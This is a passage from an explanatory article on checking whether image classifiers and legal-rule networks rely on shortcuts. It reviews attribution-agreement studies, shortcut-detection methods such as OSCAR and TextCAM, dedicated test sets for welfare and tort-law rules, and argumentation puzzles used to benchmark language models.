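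To test a rule, researchers need an outcome that depends on neither the rule nor the network. For the seven-point checklist, they could look up biopsy results for the moles on which the network and the checklist disagree. If the network is right more often, the checklist needs revising for those cases. This still wouldn't show that the network's reasoning is sound, because a shortcut could also beat a weak rule.

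### The study of 195 image classifiers

Bang and colleagues also measured agreement for 195 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks had between 1 million and 200 million parameters, and their accuracies spanned more than 25 percentage points. They used ImageNet's bounding boxes as the rule regions. They made gradient maps for all the networks and Grad-CAM maps for the 150 with convolutional layers, which Grad-CAM requires.

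The scores depended heavily on the attribution method. Mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.2 would be high for gradients but low for Grad-CAM. Transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but Bang and colleagues conclude that the two designs' scores aren't directly comparable, because gradient maps of transformers tend to highlight rectangular patches.

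The choice of metric mattered less for ranking the networks. The order by mean IoU and the order by pointing-game hit rate had a rank correlation of 0.902. That is high enough for broad comparisons, but networks with similar scores can still change places, as the first two rows here show:

| Network | Map | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S24 (transformer) | Gradient | 85% | 0.05 | 51% |
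| ResNeSt-269e (convolutional) | Gradient | 85% | 0.07 | 45% |
| MobileNetV3-Small (convolutional) | Gradient | 63% | 0.13 | 78% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (convolutional) | Grad-CAM | 82% | 0.35 | 68% |
| RegNetY-1.6GF (convolutional) | Grad-CAM | 81% | 0.57 | 89% |

Agreement doesn't always rise with accuracy. ConvNeXt-Tiny and RegNetY-1.6GF are almost equally accurate, but their hit rates differ by 21 points. MobileNetV3-Small is 22 points less accurate than ResNeSt-269e, yet its agreement is much higher on both measures. Both of these networks are convolutional, so the difference between designs can't explain this. Bang and colleagues think the large bounding boxes may favour MobileNet's less focused maps. A network can also rely on a shortcut inside the box.

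Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared 84 networks with maps from an online game in which players reveal the parts of a picture they think identify the object. They divided each network's rank correlation with the human maps by the correlation between groups of players, 0.66. The network that agreed most with people reached 38% of the human level. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt with 85.8% accuracy, reached only 22%, the same as a network with 63% accuracy.

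*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that agreement rose with accuracy among weaker networks but fell among the strongest. It attributes the fall to networks using other features, such as background textures and watermarks. This is plausible, but the comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks used gradient-based maps, so the maps could account for some of the decline.

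Bang and colleagues expected networks with higher agreement to adapt better to new tasks. They trained a simple classifier on the features each network had learned from ImageNet, using one example per class from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Performance did not correlate with agreement. They suggest that agreement may not predict generalisation, or that the CIFAR-100 pictures are too simple for it to matter, since most contain a single object. Because the test measures how useful a network's features are for learning new classes, it does not show whether agreement predicts a network's reliability on its original task when a shortcut stops working.

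### Why there is no universal pass mark

With a fixed pass mark, such as an IoU of 0.5, every network in the study would fail under gradient maps and some would pass under Grad-CAM. A fixed mark also doesn't account for how closely people agree with one another. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four networks to write captions and recorded where 49 people looked in the same photographs. They compared people's gaze with the networks' attention weights, which set how much each part of the image contributes to the next word. When the task was to describe the scene, the best network's correlation with human gaze was 0.222, or 89% of the 0.248 correlation between two people.

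Christian and colleagues compared four networks that had the same training data and settings and differed only in design. Those that wrote captions with an LSTM, an older design for handling sequences, reached 81–89% of the human level across two tasks, while those that used a transformer reached 47–74%. But the LSTM networks spread their attention widely over the image, and their attention changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did. The networks with the highest agreement were therefore the ones that adapted least to the task.

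A threshold can still be useful within one setting, where the attribution method, cut-off, network design and rule regions stay the same. Researchers could train several networks with a known shortcut and several without it, and see which scores separate the two groups. One pair would not be enough. For example, one biased and one unbiased smile classifier had hit rates of 0% and 26.3% for the mouth, so a threshold of 10% would have looked safe. But it would have rejected network B, which was 92% accurate and showed no sign of using hair.

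## Agreement produced by shortcuts

A shortcut lowers the agreement score only if it moves the network's evidence outside the rule region, as the coloured box did for the digits and hair did for the smiles. The evidence can stay inside the region when a network uses the wrong property of the right object, such as an apple's redness, or a property of the whole image, such as its blur. A shortcut can also lie outside the region in so few cases that the average score hardly changes.

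### The wrong property of the right object

In *TextCAM*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) passed rendered pictures of red and blue cubes and balls through one fixed image network and trained two small classifiers on its output, one to name the object's shape and the other its colour. For a red ball, the two classifiers' Grad-CAM maps are nearly identical because both highlight the ball. Under any score based on location, the colour classifier would therefore agree with the rule "the object's shape decides" about as well as the shape classifier does.

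The maps match because Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of filter grids, and the two classifiers share the grids and differ only in their weights. Suppose one filter outputs 5 wherever something is round, and another outputs 5 wherever something is red. For an image of a red ball, both grids have a 5 at the ball and 0 everywhere else, so a shape classifier with weights (1, 0) and a colour classifier with weights (0, 1) have the same map.

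TextCAM adds words to the map. For each filter, it collects the images that produce the strongest and weakest responses. CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, converts these images to vectors, and TextCAM finds the direction that best separates the two groups. It then adds up the filters' directions, using the weights from the map, and finds the words closest to the result. With six words to choose from, it picked the right property for all 100 test images for each of the two classifiers.

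This was a favourable case because the pictures included every combination of colour and shape. If every apple in a collection is red, a redness filter and a roundness filter may respond most strongly to the same apples, which would make their directions hard to tell apart. The words may therefore be least reliable when the data contain a perfect shortcut. In a less controlled test, Zhao and colleagues found mostly shape words for networks trained on sketches and relatively more colour words for one trained on clip art. The result is plausible because sketches have little colour, but it doesn't measure what the networks used.

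### Shortcuts across the whole image or in few cases

A cue that covers the whole image also covers the rule region. If one hospital's scanner gives its images a distinctive texture, that texture is present inside every tumour outline in those images, so a map that highlights the tumour doesn't rule out that the network is using the texture.

Overlapping cues are also hard to separate by eye. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of background texture and a colour cast, which occupy the same pixels. It recommends SpRAy, a method that clusters attribution maps, and suggests using maps from a deeper layer of the network, where separate channels tend to capture separate concepts. The clusters can reveal groups of images on which the network uses different strategies. People cannot read these deeper maps as pictures,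 so someone still has to inspect each cluster's images and work out what they have in common.

Averaging can hide rare shortcuts. If evidence precision is 0.80 on 85% of images and 0.20 on the 15% that have a watermark, the average is still 0.71.

In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) tested how common a shortcut has to be before it shows up. They trained networks to tell horses from zebras, adding a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They used a segmentation program to divide the test photographs into named parts, such as eyes, mane and watermark, and ranked the parts by average importance. The names let them average the watermark's importance across photographs even though its position varied.

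The watermark stood out in the maps once 15% of the training zebras had one. At 25%, accuracy on clean and watermarked test photographs still differed by only 3.6 percentage points, so the accuracy test would have missed the shortcut at 15%. As more training zebras were watermarked, the difference eventually reached 50 points, because the network classified every animal without a watermark as a horse. But Hinns and Martens had included "watermark" in their list of parts, and they made the maps on fully watermarked test data.

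In a natural test set, the result can depend on how the average treats images without the part. In one of their tables, the watermark has an average importance of 0.0135 and the mane 0.0051. Suppose only a fifth of the images had a watermark, roughly its frequency among the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection. The watermark's average would stay at 0.0135 if it included only those images, but would fall to 0.0027 if the others were counted as 0. The watermark would then rank below the mane, provided the mane appeared in every image.

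### Searching for an unknown shortcut

In 2022 Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and planted one of three artefacts in a single class of the training data: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on an artefact, and trained five networks for each condition. They then tested three kinds of explanation:

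- attribution maps from input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation
- concept activation scores, which measure how a class score responds when the network's internal state moves towards a concept that the user defines with example images
- influence functions, which rank training images by their effect on the network's error for a given test image

They compared attribution maps using a visual similarity score (SSIM), treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range over the four attribution methods for hand X-rays:

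| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on images with the artefact, and an ideal map showing only the artefact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Shortcut network and sound network on images without the artefact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Shortcut network and sound network on images with the artefact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps showed the tag fairly well when the image contained it, but they did not show the blur, even though the ideal map showed exactly where the blur was.

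The maps also raised false alarms. On dog photographs with a tag, their similarity to the ideal map was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that did not, so a highlighted tag was poor evidence that the network used it. Some of this similarity may come from how the score is calculated, since two mostly blank maps match over most of their area.

Concept activation scores detected the tag and the stripes if the user tested for them, but not the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, didn't reveal that anything was wrong. Influence functions ranked tagged training images highest when the test image had a tag. But every tagged training image belonged to the same class, so the top of the list also looked more consistent, which could make a user more confident in the network.

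In the study with 200 people, participants rated how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without an explanation, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4. Among participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, the median was 3 with each kind of explanation, which is not a rejection. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 only in the group that saw concept activation scores.

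### The reply: information that people do not notice

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. They generated heat maps of pure noise and scored them with the measure in the table's top row. The noise scored 0.965 and a perfect explanation scored 1, so a high score means very little without a baseline.

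A baseline would also help interpret the middle row. Three of the four methods had values of 0.35 to 0.39 for the tag, which is only weak similarity, so the shortcut networks' maps differed from the sound networks' maps even on clean X-rays. But two sound networks with different random starting points might differ just as much.

Cardozo and colleagues replace the human with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They showed the classifier one explanation at a time, and it had to predict which group the network came from. It learned from 70 networks in each group, and its accuracy on explanations from the other 30 is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The first number in each cell is for flat shapes and the second is for rendered 3D scenes:

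| Artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential training images | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.72 |
| Noise over the whole image | 0.72, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.57 |

In the 3D scenes, the maps revealed the noise shortcut 98% of the time even for noise-free images from an unrelated class, although a person would see nothing unusual in those maps.

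The two papers make different assumptions. Adebayo and colleagues consider a person with a single network who has to notice an unfamiliar problem. Cardozo and colleagues give their classifier a large set of already labelled networks, all with the same planted artefact. Anyone who could build that set would already know which cue to test. The classifier can also exploit any difference between the two labelled groups, and training on different data may change the maps in ways that have little to do with using the artefact. Both results can be right, since the maps may contain signs of a shortcut that are recognisable only by comparison with other networks.

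### OSCAR: comparison with a network that predicts the shortcut

Two extra networks may be enough if there is a particular suspect. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced a method called OSCAR, which compares three networks:

- T, the network under test
- S, a network that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex
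- B, a reference network that does the same task as T but learned from data in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label

The program divides each attribution map into regions and ranks the regions by average importance. It then takes each region's median rank across the test images to produce one list per network.

T and S might have similar lists simply because both tasks involve the middle of the image. OSCAR therefore removes the part of each list that B can explain. It fits a straight line that predicts T's ranks from B's and keeps the errors, e_T. It does the same for S to get e_S, and calculates the partial correlation:

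ρ(T, S | B) = correlation between e_T and e_S

If r is the ordinary correlation between two lists, this equals:

ρ(T, S | B) = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

For example, with r_TS = 0.7, r_TB = 0.5 and r_SB = 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.5/0.79 = 0.63. If r_TS were only 0.2, the partial correlation would be 0, because we would expect a correlation of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from B alone.

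The method also shows where the similarity comes from. The program rescales each set of errors to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and multiplies the two values for each region:

contribution of region i = z_T,i × z_S,i

Adding up the contributions of all n regions and dividing by n − 1 gives the partial correlation.

Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs that included only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The partial correlation with a network that predicts gender was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the network design and the regions. It was 0.76 to 0.92 for a network that detects fluid around the lungs, with sex as the shortcut, and 0.89 for one that detects Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. When the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 40%, the correlation fell to about zero for the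 chest X-rays and below zero for the faces.

OSCAR can also help show whether a network uses an attribute or only encodes it. A simple classifier could predict gender from the internal features of the biased hair network with an AUC of 0.982, and from those of the balanced network with an AUC of 0.972. Because both networks encoded gender, the classifier's results couldn't show which one was using it as a shortcut.

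Achara and colleagues also used the contributions to weaken shortcut regions inside the hair network and strengthen task regions. For one network design, this raised accuracy on the worst of the four groups from 21% to 75%, while shuffled versions of the same map left it at 21% on average. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing those regions changed the network's answers. On chest X-rays, the same design improved only from 26% to 30%.

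The method needs labels for the suspected shortcut and enough exceptions to train the reference network. The images must be aligned so that each region means the same thing in all of them, and the attribution maps must be faithful. OSCAR estimates statistical significance by shuffling the regions individually. Neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance in a coarse Grad-CAM map, so this probably makes chance agreement look rarer than it is.

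A more basic limit is that OSCAR still compares locations. Suppose T classifies balls by colour, S predicts colour and B classifies by shape. All three maps highlight the ball, so almost nothing is left after removing what B explains. OSCAR can therefore detect a shortcut only if using it changes which locations the map highlights.

### Separate scores for each image

OSCAR's median ranks can hide a shortcut that the network uses in only some images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore calculate two partial correlations for each image x:

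shortcut alignment(x) = ρ(T, S | B)

task alignment(x) = ρ(T, B | S)

A program then searches the contribution maps for eight recurring patterns that can direct a reviewer to likely mistakes. The researchers estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used these rates to rank the other half by risk. In all five datasets, the riskiest fifth contained much more than a fifth of the errors.

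Hiding parts of the image gave less consistent results. In one test, a network separated waterbirds from landbirds, with the background as the shortcut. Hiding an eighth of the image cut accuracy by 26.5 percentage points when the hidden part was in the task regions, compared with 8.7 points for random regions. Hiding the shortcut regions raised accuracy by 1.3 points but widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 1.7 points. The gap should have narrowed if the network had relied on the background only in those regions.

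Changing the network's internal features worked better. Suppressing the shortcut regions while amplifying the task regions narrowed the gap for one chest X-ray network from 36.9 to 24.1 points. Suppression alone was unreliable for tissue slides from different hospitals and for skin photographs from different collections. Achara and colleagues suggest that staining, scanner properties and colour calibration are hard to remove by suppressing particular regions, as we would expect of shortcuts that affect the whole image.

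A bright region on a contribution map may be unimportant to both networks. If T and S both rank a region much *lower* than expected, its contribution is positive, because −2 × −2 = 4, just like 2 × 2.

### Changing a property without moving it

The direct test for a shortcut inside the rule region is to edit the object and leave it in the same place. For the apple, we could compare three pictures with the same position, size and background. The table gives invented probabilities of "apple" for two networks:

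| Object | Network that uses shape | Network that uses colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red apple | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Green apple | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Red ball | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Each effect is a difference between two rows:

effect of colour = f(red apple) − f(green apple)

effect of shape = f(red apple) − f(red ball)

For the network that uses shape, the effect of shape is 0.87 and the effect of colour is 0.02. For the network that uses colour, the effect of shape is 0.03 and the effect of colour is 0.85. The attribution maps for both networks could all highlight the object, so the agreement scores might be identical. Geirhos and colleagues' image of a cat with an elephant's skin also separates two cues, because it changes the texture but keeps the outline.

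The edited picture should resemble one the network could plausibly be given. Green apples exist, but even a network that doesn't use colour as a shortcut might do worse on a grey apple. Testing the same edits on a network trained on apples of many colours would show how much of the drop comes from the editing itself.

Testing for a cue that affects the whole image, such as blur, requires editing the whole image. The spurious score works for blur as well as for a tag because it counts changed answers and doesn't use a map. Researchers can also remove the cue by giving every image the same sharpness or staining. Oh and colleagues' infrared cancer networks were about as accurate on tiles of a single average colour, so they must have relied on little more than overall colour.

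Accuracy after such an edit should be reported separately for cases where the shortcut points to the right answer and cases where it doesn't, because a single average can hide a serious failure. The biased hair network, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 68% but an accuracy of only 21% in its worst group.

An average can also overstate how well a repair worked. Zhao and colleagues trained a shape classifier on images in which 90% of cubes were blue, 90% of balls red and 90% of cylinders yellow. They then set to zero the 175 of its 2,048 channels that were most useful for predicting colour. The Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same, but accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.3% on test images with balanced colours, and from 87.7% to 95.3% on images with the original colour bias. They conclude that the edit reduced the classifier's reliance on the colour shortcut.

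These figures allow a rough estimate for each group. Colour matches the usual shape in 90% of the biased images and a third of the balanced ones. If accuracy within each group is the same in both sets, there are two equations for the two unknown accuracies, and solving them gives:

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches the usual shape | 90% | 97% |
| Colour doesn't match | 69% | 78% |
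| Difference | 21 points | 19 points |

The edit helped almost as much when colour pointed to the right answer as when it pointed to a wrong one, so most of the improvement seems to have come from something other than breaking the link between colour and shape. The estimate is uncertain because each set has only 300 images, and about 30 of the images in the biased set have an unusual colour. Counting the correct answers in each group directly would give a more reliable comparison, and zeroing 175 randomly chosen channels would show whether the gain had anything to do with colour.

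## Testing each condition of the rule with constructed cases

Editing an apple's colour tests one property of one object. A rule with several conditions needs a similar test for each of them, because a network can ignore some conditions and still get most cases right. Steging and colleagues propose a method with three steps:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on ordinary cases, and continue only if it is high enough.
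2. For each condition of interest, build a *dedicated test set* in which all the other conditions hold and the variables behind this one take their full range of values.
3. Check whether the network's answers follow that condition.

In such a set, the right answer depends only on the remaining condition, so a network that ignores it will do badly. Steging and colleagues compare this to unit testing, in which programmers test each part of a program separately. The method uses only inputs and outputs, so it doesn't depend on whether an attribution map is faithful.

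### The welfare-benefit rule

Bench-Capon's invented benefit pays pensioners' costs for visiting a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only if all six conditions hold. The last column gives the chance that each one holds when the values are random, calculated from the ranges that Steging and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment:

| Condition | Holds by chance |
|---|---|
| 1. Aged at least 60 (women) or 65 (men) | 38% |
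| 2. Paid at least four of the last five contributions | 19% |
| 3. Is the patient's spouse | 50% |
| 4. Is not absent from the UK | 50% |
| 5. Has less than £3,000 in capital | 30% |
| 6. Lives less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if an out-patient | 50% |

These conditions depend on 12 variables. Bench-Capon added 52 noise variables, which have no effect on the answer, to see whether a network could find the relevant ones. In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues rank the conditions by expected difficulty, with the spouse condition easiest and conditions 1 and 6 hardest, because in those two the effect of one variable depends on another.

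Half of the cases were eligible. Bench-Capon's program divided the ineligible cases equally among the conditions, making each case fail its assigned condition and filling in the other variables at random. Most of the ineligible cases therefore failed several conditions at once (4.1 on average, according to Steging and colleagues).

This makes some conditions almost unnecessary. Suppose a network applies conditions 2 to 5 correctly and assumes that 1 and 6 always hold. Among 2,400 cases, 1,200 are ineligible, and the network rejects the 800 designed to fail on a condition it knows. The other 400 were designed to fail on age or distance, but their remaining values are random. Bench-Capon assumes that each condition holds half the time, so all four known conditions hold in 1/16 of these cases:

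wrongly approved = 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25

accuracy = 1 − 25/2,400, or just over 98.95%

His three networks scored between 98.75% and 99.25%. When he plotted their output against age, with every other condition satisfied, two of the three approved people of almost any age.

The estimate is a little low for the repeat experiment, where conditions 2 and 5 hold less than half the time. Given the probabilities in the table, all four known conditions hold in 0.19 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.4% of the 400 cases. The network would make about six mistakes and score 99.8%.

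Other learning methods have left out a different condition. *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law* describes a program called HeRo that learned a highly accurate set of rules from the same data, but none of those rules mentioned contributions. The problem is therefore largely in the data, since several incomplete rules fit them almost equally well.

### Repeating the experiment

Steging and colleagues trained networks on ordinary cases like Bench-Capon's and on "fail-one" cases, in which every ineligible person fails on exactly one condition. They built dedicated test sets for condition 1 (age and gender) and condition 6 (patient type and distance). The table gives their average accuracies over 50 runs for networks with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between the inputs and the output:

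| Training cases | Ordinary test | Fail-one test | Age-gender test | Patient-distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 fail-one | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 fail-one | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

In the third row, the networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases were almost perfect on the ordinary test but scored 60.22% on the age-gender test, barely more than the 57.5% they would have scored by rejecting everyone. If they approved all the eligible people, who made up 42.5% of that test, they rejected only about 31% of those who were too young.

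The networks must have made other mistakes too. A network that ignored conditions 1 and 6 completely but was otherwise perfect would miss a third of the ineligible cases in the fail-one test and score 83.3%. These networks scored 80.98%, even though they had partly learned both conditions. The other four conditions had no dedicated tests, so we can't tell where the extra mistakes came from.

Training on fail-one cases raised the two dedicated test scores to 98.51% and 97.17%. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell from 99.80% to 99.64%, so anyone choosing by ordinary accuracy would have picked the networks that scored lower on the dedicated tests.

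The networks could learn the difficult conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the rule to conditions 1 and 6 and removed the noise variables, networks trained on ordinary cases scored 99.68% on the age-gender test and 97.75% on the patient-distance test. With only two conditions, ineligible people often failed just one, so the networks had many examples in which that condition decided the answer.

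A network can score well on a dedicated test without learning the condition being tested. The age-gender test for the full rule used only ages that are multiples of five. Gender matters only from 60 to 64, so the only affected group in the test was men aged 60, one of its 40 combinations of age and gender. A network that ignored gender and used 60 as everyone's pension age would score 97.5%, one point below the best result in the table.

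Plotting the output against age is more informative here. Bench-Capon's original fail-one networks began approving women at 45 and men at 50, so they had learned the five-year difference but put both ages 15 years too low. In the repeat experiment with 50,000 fail-one cases, the average output of the networks with three hidden layers changed at the correct ages, 60 for women and 65 for men.

### Imputability in Dutch tort law

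Steging and colleagues also tried the method on a real law. Under the Dutch civil code, people must repair the damage from an unlawful act only if the act can be imputed to them. An act can be imputed to someone if it was their fault, or if they are answerable for its cause by law or by common opinion. (The published formulas swap the names of the unlawfulness and imputability conditions, but the text of the law and the make-up of the test set show which is which.) The full rule has five conditions and ten yes/no variables, which gives 1,024 possible cases, 112 of them with a duty to repair.

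Networks trained on 500 cases, half of them with a duty to repair, scored 98% to 99% on ordinary tests. On the dedicated test for imputability they scored 91% to 94%, depending on the number of hidden layers. That is only a few points above the 87.5% that a network would score by always answering "duty". Any one of the three grounds makes an act imputable, so "duty" is the correct answer for seven of the eight combinations of grounds.

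The important cases are those where the act is not imputable. Steging and colleagues report that networks with three hidden layers wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of them. If those networks made no mistakes on the imputable cases, their accuracy of 91.45% implies an error rate of about 68% on the non-imputable ones. The two error rates don't quite match, but at either rate the networks largely ignored imputability.

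A better summary for such a lopsided test is the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and TN are the numbers of correct "duty" and "no duty" answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong ones. A perfect network scores 1. A network that always answers "duty" has no TN or FN, so the top of the fraction is 0, and by convention it scores 0. *Responsible AI* (Steging, 2022), a seminar on this work, gave an MCC of only 0.2582 alongside the accuracy of 91.45%. Reporting the accuracy separately for imputable and non-imputable acts would show the same problem more plainly.

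The make-up of the training data probably explains the failure. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty fail on imputability alone. A training set of 500 has 250 cases without a duty, so we would expect imputability alone to decide the answer in about 250 × 16/912 = 4.4 of them. Because such cases are rare, a network that ignored imputability but got everything else right would still score about 99.1% on an ordinary test.

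With 5,000 training cases, networks with one or two hidden layers scored 100% on every test. But those training sets covered all the possible cases, and Steging and colleagues point out that a lookup table would do as well.

### The right variables in the wrong combination

The welfare networks are also an unusually clear test of attribution methods, because we know both the rule and how badly the networks follow it. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied SHAP to 500 ordinary cases for each network and LIME to ten. The LIME results did not contradict the SHAP results.

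SHAP revealed the problem in a network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases. Gender and patient type were missing from the 20 most important variables, and distance was about as important as the noise. Comparing these results with the rule's list of 12 variables would have shown that something was wrong.

Networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases scored only 64.44% on the patient-distance test. They used both patient type and distance but combined them wrongly. The comparison with the rule would not have revealed this error. Patient type and distance now ranked highly, the noise variables ranked low, and the only relevant variable without a high value was gender, which matters for very few people. If we count the other 11 relevant variables as the network's important variables, evidence precision is 1 and rule coverage is 11/12 = 0.92.

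Condition 6 is a version of *exclusive-or*, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. The condition holds when the patient is an in-patient or the visiting spouse lives far away, but not both. Neither variable alone predicts eligibility, because either kind of patient may have a spouse who lives near or far.

Any method that looks at one variable at a time fails here. Bench-Capon had run a network in reverse, feeding in the answer "eligible" and reading off a typical value for each input. A value of 0.5 meant the input was uninformative. Distance came out at 0.56 and patient type at 0.41, while two of the noise variables reached 0.78 and 0.72.

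SHAP does detect the two variables, because it also measures what they add together. Suppose the other conditions hold and the four combinations of patient type and distance are equally common. For an in-patient whose spouse lives nearby, the correct rule gives:

v(nothing) = v(patient type) = v(distance) = 0.5, and v(both) = 1

Each variable adds 0 if we reveal it first and 0.5 if we reveal it second, so each gets a credit of 0.25. The next table compares the correct rule with two wrong ones, where 1 means "approve":

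| | Correct rule | Reversed rule | Rejects only distant in-patient cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient, near | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In-patient, far | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-patient, near | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Out-patient, far | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average size of credit to patient type | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average size of credit to distance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy on a dedicated test | 100% | 0% | 75% |

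All three rules have exactly the same average importance for both variables, although one of the rules is wrong in every case. The credits for individual cases differ. For the near in-patient, for example, they are +0.25 under the correct rule and −0.25 under the reversed one. A ranking by average size discards these differences, and so does any agreement score based on the ranking. A list of important variables can support the claim that a network uses the right features, but testing how it combines them requires cases in which the combination determines the answer.

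### Small, inconsistent and incomplete data

The welfare and tort-law data contain no errors or gaps, unlike most real court records. *Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2023) tested the method under worse conditions. The paper used a model of the right to a fair trial, Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, that other researchers had built with legal experts. It has 32 yes/no factors grouped under five issues, and in this model a court finds a violation only if all five are true.

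They generated artificial cases from the model and built a dedicated test set for each issue. They also added a fourth step to the method: if a network does badly on a dedicated test, retrain it on tailored cases, which here meant that every case without a violation failed on exactly one issue. The table gives the average MCC over 100 runs with 5,000 clean training cases, multiplied by 100:

| Test set | Trained on ordinary cases | Trained on tailored cases |
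|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

Issues 3 and 5 are the most complex, and the networks learned them least well. The tailored cases helped most on these two issues and also slightly improved the ordinary score, whereas the fail-one cases had lowered it in the welfare experiments.

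Steging and colleagues then damaged the training data in three ways, always testing on clean cases:

- They varied the number of training cases from 10 to 40,000. The advantage of tailored cases was largest in small datasets, which are common in law.
- They flipped some of the factors without changing the verdict. Tailored cases did better on the ordinary test until about 30% of the factors were wrong, and on the dedicated tests until about 40% were.
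- They replaced some factors with 0.5 to represent missing facts. Tailored cases did better at every level until all the facts were missing.

These results are encouraging, but the damage was random. Real errors are likely to cluster, for example when a change in the law affects every older case of one kind. Producing the tailored cases also required the complete rule, and anyone with that rule could apply it directly and get better answers than the network, as Steging and colleagues acknowledge.

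### Constructed cases for language models

The same approach works for language models, which can read the rule and the case in words. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) generated puzzles with one rule: believe a witness unless somebody says the witness is lying. If Alice says the train is late and Bob says Alice is lying, we should not believe that the train is late. If a third witness says Bob is lying, we should believe Alice again. The right answer is therefore "yes" for an odd number of witnesses and "no" for an even number.

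A model that always treated the first witness as truthful would be right on every chain with an odd number of witnesses and wrong on every chain with an even number. GPT-4o got 72% of chains of up to 25 witnesses right and came close to this pattern. It did poorly at every even length from four up, but was nearly perfect with two witnesses. OpenAI's o1-preview got all 75 of its chains right. These models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how varying one property of a puzzle can reveal a specific wrong rule.

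Lopsided answers were a problem here too. In a harder version where several chains of witnesses challenged the first, the right answer was "yes" for only 8.85% of the puzzles. Always answering "no" would have scored 91%, more than the 87% scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate of the six models tested on the full set.

Results for a commercial model can also go out of date quickly. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases about an invented spacecraft law right. The seven failures were not random slips, since the model failed each one again in all ten repeat runs. By April, the error rate on the 68 cases had fallen from 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. The paper comes from Aethis, a company with an interest in finding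 such failures because it is developing a rule engine as an alternative to language models. But the change between March and April is a good reason to record the date of a test and repeat it.

### Impossible cases and incomplete rules

Some constructed cases could never occur, such as the five-year-olds in the age-gender test who have a spouse in hospital and have paid at least four years of contributions. A network that approves them breaks the rule, but the error would affect no real claimant. A mistake about a 58-year-old matters much more, yet the overall score counts both errors equally. It would be sensible to report the score for plausible ages separately and to include more cases near the thresholds.

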